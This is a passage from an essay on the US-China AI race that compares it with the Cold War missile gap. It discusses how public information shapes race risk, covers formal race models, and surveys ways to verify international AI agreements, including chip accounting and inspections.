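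### When interested people are right

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount someone's testimony, but it is not evidence about the rival. If a contractor would warn of a Chinese lead whether or not there was one, the warning should not make the listener think a lead is more or less likely. Amodei had commercial reasons to play down DeepSeek in January 2025, but his estimate of how far behind it was has held up well.

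Transformer acknowledges that some promoters of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also discloses its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation also funded work at CSET and RAND. Several former CSET staff helped design the 2022 export controls, which rested partly on fear of Chinese AI. But CSET also published the studies showing that Americans had exaggerated Chinese government spending, so a reader could not predict the research's findings from who funded it.

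In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the narrative of an AI race could itself do harm by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and by raising the risk of conflict. But they also thought the narrative reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambitions and companies' competition for a few skilled researchers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China that the race to artificial general intelligence is real but is among American companies, with China as the justification. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

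The evidence for this is good as far as public statements go. China's main plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention AGI, and its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But uneven openness affects this evidence too. American race talk is easy to collect because companies lobby in public hearings, buy newspaper advertisements and file public comments. If Chinese companies use the American threat to get subsidies from Beijing, most of that happens where foreign scholars cannot count it. PLA Daily's call for faster adoption after the Iran war is a visible example of Chinese writers doing this. The imbalance in race talk is therefore probably smaller than it looks, though the absence of a large state programme does not depend on how much each side says in public.

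### Causing, spreading and correcting the error

"Openness distorts estimates" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that uneven openness causes the error is the weakest. Americans and Britons overrated an open Japan, and Soviet officers overrated an open United States. In the missile gap, services looking at the same closed rival disagreed by a factor of four. Secrecy seems to determine how far an estimate can stray before anyone can refute it, while domestic interests and analysts' prior beliefs help determine whether it is too high or too low. Prior beliefs alone were enough to produce the low forecasts of the 1960s, which ran against the Air Force's interest.

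There is better evidence that an open society spreads an inflated claim once somebody has made it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often presented national rivalry as a reason for light regulation. Several senators linked unfettered development to American values after the witnesses had done so. Some may have already believed in that link, so the sequence alone does not prove that the witnesses persuaded them. A hearing also gives a company's argument an official setting and a permanent public transcript.

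The claims also reach other countries. The Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025, a few days before an international AI conference opened in Shanghai. The administration wrote in its first line that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. University of Cambridge essays, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warn more generally that talk of a race can create one, even if the talk was inaccurate at first.

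Openness corrects errors too, but slowly and not in every case. Reporters exposed Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim years after he made it. Campaign finance law revealed much of the AI industry's political spending, though some groups do not have to name their donors. The Fifth Generation project's published results lowered expectations for it within about ten years, but Britain and the United States had already spent money responding to it. In the missile gap, the decisive corrections came from secret satellites and a spy. When officials gave Congress a lower, more accurate estimate in 1960, the open hearing made it look like a trick.

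The correction is now much quicker for AI models, because anyone can download most Chinese ones and test a company's boasts within weeks. No such test exists for the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, so the people who gain from that claim can keep making it.

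## Would better information slow a race?

In September 1961, satellite photographs convinced American intelligence that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles. If fear of a missile gap was driving the American build-up, the lower estimate should have slowed it. The United States did buy far fewer missiles than its Air Force wanted, but still deployed 1,000 of a new type during the 1960s.

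### What the United States built anyway

The new missile was the Minuteman, which burned solid fuel and could be kept ready in an underground silo. Early in 1961, before the photographs settled the question, Kennedy had doubled Minuteman production capacity and sped up work on submarines for the Polaris missile.

That autumn Defence Secretary McNamara proposed how many missiles to buy. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and thought Moscow was building at a deliberate pace. The Air Force and the Navy wanted almost twice as many missiles as he recommended.

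| Planned for mid-1967 | McNamara | Air Force and Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutemen in silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| Mobile Minutemen | 100 | 300 |
| Polaris missiles on submarines | 656 | 720 |
| Older Atlas and Titan missiles | 231 | 249 |
| Total | 1,887 | 3,569 |

McNamara objected mainly that the larger force would cost about $10 billion more over five years and achieve little. By his calculations, either force would destroy about 79% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities after a Soviet first strike. He also opposed building a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack. He wrote that this was probably impossible and would put Soviet leaders "in a position which they would be likely to consider intolerable".

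The lower count of Soviet missiles made restraint easier to defend, but McNamara's case didn't depend on it. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 missiles in mid-1964, and pointed out that the United States would have about 850 by then, as many as the Air Force feared the Soviet Union might have. Satellites could not photograph missiles that Soviet leaders had not yet decided to build, so McNamara's list of targets for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites. He had no evidence at the time that the Soviet Union was hardening its sites.

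Two years later, the case for more Minutemen had little to do with how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon compared forces of different sizes for the new president. The Pentagon wanted to be able to kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. If American weapons worked as expected, the United States would exceed both figures without any Minutemen. On pessimistic assumptions, it needed about 1,000, which would kill 30% of the population and destroy 51% of industry. Another 400 would raise those figures only to 33% and 54%. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a later paper on its plans for 1967 to 1971, the Pentagon kept the force at 1,000.

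President Lyndon Johnson, who as a senator had attacked the falling estimates of 1960, came to think that the high ones had wasted money. In March 1967 he told an audience in Nashville that satellites had shown American guesses about Soviet missiles to be far off. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said. Johnson was defending the cost of the space programme, so he had a reason to make the savings from satellites sound large. He was also describing the cost of an old error, which satellites had corrected more than five years earlier. The United States had continued to build missiles after that correction.

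Correcting the missile gap estimate may have saved a good deal of money, since the Air Force had asked for 2,600 Minutemen. Nobody knows how many Congress would have bought if it had still believed in the gap. But the correction came after Kennedy had committed himself to a build-up, and officials were still uncertain about Soviet plans. Soviet leaders could read American missile numbers in the newspapers, but they still built up their own force, which had 1,371 intercontinental launchers by mid-1970.

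### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. He said that even after a surprise attack, it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit by striking first. The White House had approved the speech, partly to answer Nikita Khrushchev's threats over Berlin. Within days the Soviet defence minister replied that the threat did not frighten his country.

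In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and some historians connect that decision to the speech. He had gained influence from missiles he did not have, and the speech ended the bluff. Sending some of his many shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States, was a quick way to make up for the intercontinental ones he lacked.

Other historians put more weight on Khrushchev's wish to defend Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, and could cite them as a precedent. In his memoirs he named the defence of Cuba as his main purpose but added that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power.

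Khrushchev learned from the speech that the Americans knew how few missiles he had. If that contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba, then publicly correcting an overestimate led a bluffing rival to arm in earnest. The link is plausible but unproven, because he made the decision seven months after the speech and had several other motives.

### When knowing the rival's strength raises the danger

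Better information could also make a race more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

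Armstrong and colleagues then compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the last case, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it takes 30% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking bigger risks.

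A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. The winner is then likely to be reckless only if every team is weak, because otherwise a stronger, more careful team wins. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close, which can easily happen even when both are strong.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the paper's formulas with invented values.

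| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill counts for more (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Milder rivals, skill counts for less (*e* = 0.25, *µ* = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 19% |

In the model, public information makes a race more dangerous between bitter rivals and safer between milder ones. Ignorance is always safest, but governments can hardly be ignorant of their own programmes.

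Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, which is too strict for real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, two states compete, and the chance that state 1 wins is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. Each state's *k* is its capability minus its safety, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose *k* is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if *m* = 1 and 95% of the time if *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

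Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when leads are very decisive, above about *m* = 6 in their main simulation. Below that, a state gains little by cutting corners, and a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take desperate risks. They also find that a state that minds disasters less makes its rival less careful, so a democracy takes more risks against a reckless autocracy than against another democracy.

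They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close together |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk |
| Capabilities public | States that gave up nuclear weapons by treaty: low risk | Space race after Sputnik: high risk |

The missile race is weaker evidence for Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument than it seems. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But by their own figures, the United States built almost all of its missiles after it learned the truth in 1961, going from 40 that year to more than 1,000 by 1965. South Africa is also a weak example, because it had no close rival able to race it. Sputnik is better evidence. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little urgency, but the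 United States launched its own satellite within four months of the Soviet one.

Accurate news that the AI race is close is dangerous if either Washington or Beijing believes a small lead would be decisive. If a lead gives only a temporary advantage, the same news should do little harm. Most American estimates, which anyone can check, put the gap between the two countries' best models at four to nine months. Better tests would make both governments more certain of the size of that gap, but not of how much advantage it gives.

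These models can't show whether information would stop a race, because they assume one is already under way and predict only how carefully the competitors will act. They also cover a single round, whereas governments watch each other for years and can change course.

### Hiding methods and hiding progress

A state can keep secret how it does something, how much progress it has made, or both. The Manhattan Project hid both from the public, but Soviet spies learned many of its methods, which probably gave the Soviet Union the bomb a year or two sooner. American intelligence badly misjudged Soviet progress.

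A rival can use news of progress to judge how large the gap is, and news of methods to help close it. A published test score reveals little beyond progress. Releasing a model's weights also reveals progress, but it gives rivals the model itself.

The size of the gap between rivals matters for proposals to calm a race by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the state behind it gives up one dangerous kind of technology. When being first is worth a great deal, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers a risky technology that a lagging state could deploy. A moderately hostile laggard waits to deploy it until it has caught up, so helping it catch up could bring the danger sooner.

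A state that wanted to reassure a rival without helping it could therefore publish its progress and keep its methods secret. But a score may be a bluff if nobody can check it, and checking usually requires access to the model. To prove a closed model's score to Beijing, an American company would need testers whom Chinese officials trusted and who could use the model but not copy it.

### Deals that need no inspectors

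Rivals may do better by agreeing to limit what they build, and such agreements also depend on what each side can see. Coe and Vaynman, who studied the Iraq inspections, developed a general theory of why these agreements are rare. In their model, one state offers a rival better terms in return for restraint, watches for secret arming, and withdraws the terms if it discovers cheating.

If the watching state has only its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible when

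δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a benefit next period, compared with the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance per period of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| *k* | Cost of one period's effort to arm | 0.05 |
| *S* | Value that the deal creates for both states, compared with its collapse | 0.5 |
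| *G* | Gain to the cheat from being armed, compared with being caught and punished | 5 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. The cheat loses the rewards of the deal if the effort succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, and also if it fails and the other state notices. With the invented values:

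0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5 ≥ −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5

0.045 + 0.405τ ≥ 0.40

τ ≥ 0.877

The watching state therefore needs about an 88% chance of catching a cheat in each period. If the weapons mattered less and *G* were 3, a 43% chance would be enough. If they mattered more and *G* were 5.5, it would need a 99% chance. The state needs much better intelligence about decisive weapons than about minor ones.

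Inspectors can raise τ when satellites and spies don't reveal enough, but they also learn things that would help in an attack. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles, for example, sees where its guards and radars are. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections must reveal enough to satisfy the watching state, but not so much that it would rather use the information than keep the deal. If no level of inspection does both, the rivals go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

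The trade-off is worse for a closed society because inspectors can learn more secrets beyond what they came to check. The government hides information about the economy and the army, and the military runs the factories. In an open society, inspectors learn few extra secrets because the press already reports on these subjects and private firms own the factories. In 1951 the CIA judged that the United States would gain more incidental information from mutual inspections than the Soviet Union would, because the Soviet Union was so closed. It also expected Soviet inspectors to learn a great deal about American atomic research.

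Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could see it. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to let them in, partly because its military stocks were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. AI is more like aircraft, since the same chips can run a chatbot or a military system.

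### SALT I and the INF Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could admit Soviet inspectors either, since the inspectors might learn about American warheads.

Satellites later removed the need for inspectors. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the two countries limited missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could count launchers but not missiles. Coe and Vaynman treat the two cases as a test of their condition, because a deal became possible once τ rose.

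But the balance of forces had changed as well. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental launchers than the United States, so its leaders might have accepted limits even without better satellites. The agreement also didn't limit what satellites couldn't count, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile.

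The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. The Reagan administration at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. They nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a cereal factory. The CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether.

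The two sides settled on a narrower arrangement that let American inspectors watch the gates of one Soviet missile plant. A sensor there could detect a banned SS-20 inside its container without revealing how the permitted SS-25 worked. Soviet officials later complained that the sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev warned the Politburo that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that secrecy was protecting incompetence more than military strength. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the trade-off had become milder. But Mikhail Gorbachev may equally have wanted a deal for other reasons, and the risks may then have looked smaller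 to people who agreed with him. The sensor is stronger evidence for the theory, because it gave one side the proof it needed while hiding what the other wanted to keep secret.

### What could do the satellites' work for AI?

No single method could do for AI what counting launchers did for missiles, but several could each do part of the job.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves unseen | Does it need the rival's consent? |
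|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models | What released models can do | Unreleased models, how developers trained them, how armies use them | No, but developers must keep releasing weights |
| Satellite images of data centres | Location, size and signs of power use | What the chips are computing, small or disguised sites | No |
| Chip accounting | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Chips that nobody declared, and what any chip is doing | Yes |
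| Agreed inspections | Whether declared centres keep to the rules | Hidden centres and small projects | Yes |

Testing open-weight models is the closest equivalent to satellite reconnaissance in 1961, since it is cheap and nobody can prevent it once the weights are released. But it mostly helps Americans assess Chinese AI, and a government could stop its companies from releasing models, whereas the Soviet Union could not stop satellites from passing overhead.

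Rivals can also photograph data centres without permission, but the images are weaker evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, treats them as a supplement to stronger methods. An analyst can't tell from a photograph whether a data centre's computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, whereas a photograph of a missile silo showed most of what mattered.

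Inspectors could learn more by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they use each chip's unique identifier to check that none has gone missing, and estimates that these checks could be ready within a year. It also proposes that the parties jointly monitor what enters and leaves data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. This monitoring could be ready within two years. Neither measure would cover chips that a government had never declared.

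Inspectors would need closer access to learn what the chips are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial visits to only the largest computing clusters. Inspectors would examine chips or racks chosen at random and check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment, so they would see few trade secrets. This resembles the INF compromise, in which both sides accepted a narrow check in place of a general right of entry.

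*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. It would allow existing AI services to keep running but ban large-scale training. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions usually requires much less. Where no method could give enough assurance of compliance, owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Inspectors would learn nothing about a company's models from a switched-off chip, so this rule avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security, but nobody could use the chip.

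Baker and colleagues look for checks that would leave the chips running. They describe six largely separate methods:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The plan is meant to confirm what a computer ran without revealing the model or the data. Its proponents think governments could use the methods that rely on people fairly soon, though a state might find loyal staff who would keep quiet. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it would miss smaller ones.

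Combining two imperfect methods can make detection more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellites would catch a secret training project 60% of the time and chip records 70% of the time. If the two methods fail independently, a project would escape both 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), so the chance of detection is 88%, just enough to meet Coe and Vaynman's condition in the earlier example. But smuggling chips into a disguised building would defeat both methods at once, so the true chance of detection could be closer to 60% or 70% than to 88%.

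Detection may also need to be better for AI than it was for missiles. The gain from cheating, *G*, would be enormous if superintelligence gave its owner lasting dominance, and new methods that get more out of the same chips would raise λ, the chance that a secret project succeeds quickly. Limits on large-scale training would be the easiest to verify, because the biggest computing centres are hard to hide, but they would not cover some of the progress in "reasoning" models. Neither these limits nor the methods above would show how many Chinese or American military units use AI or how well they use it, since a drone, for example, can carry a small model trained years ago.

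### Who has more to lose from inspectors?

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the United States should find it easier than China to accept inspections, because private companies own its data centres and its press already reports on them. But those companies hold some of the country's most valuable secrets. An inspector who copied a closed American model would take far more than one who visited a Chinese company that had already published its weights. The Chinese company might have other secrets, such as its training methods, the source of its chips and its military customers. Both governments could therefore have good reasons to refuse inspections, which was also true in 1964.

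A neutral body could inspect the American and Chinese AI programs and report only whether each country was keeping to the rules. Both governments would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections to gather intelligence gives Beijing a reason not to trust such a body.

Information about AI projects could also help a rival attack them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher themselves prefer an agreed system that could halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They think the threat of sabotage can be stable only while each country can see what the others are building and disrupt it. Both are probably possible now, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips. But a government that fears sabotage has a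 strong reason to hide its projects and spread them out, which would again leave its rivals unsure what it is building.
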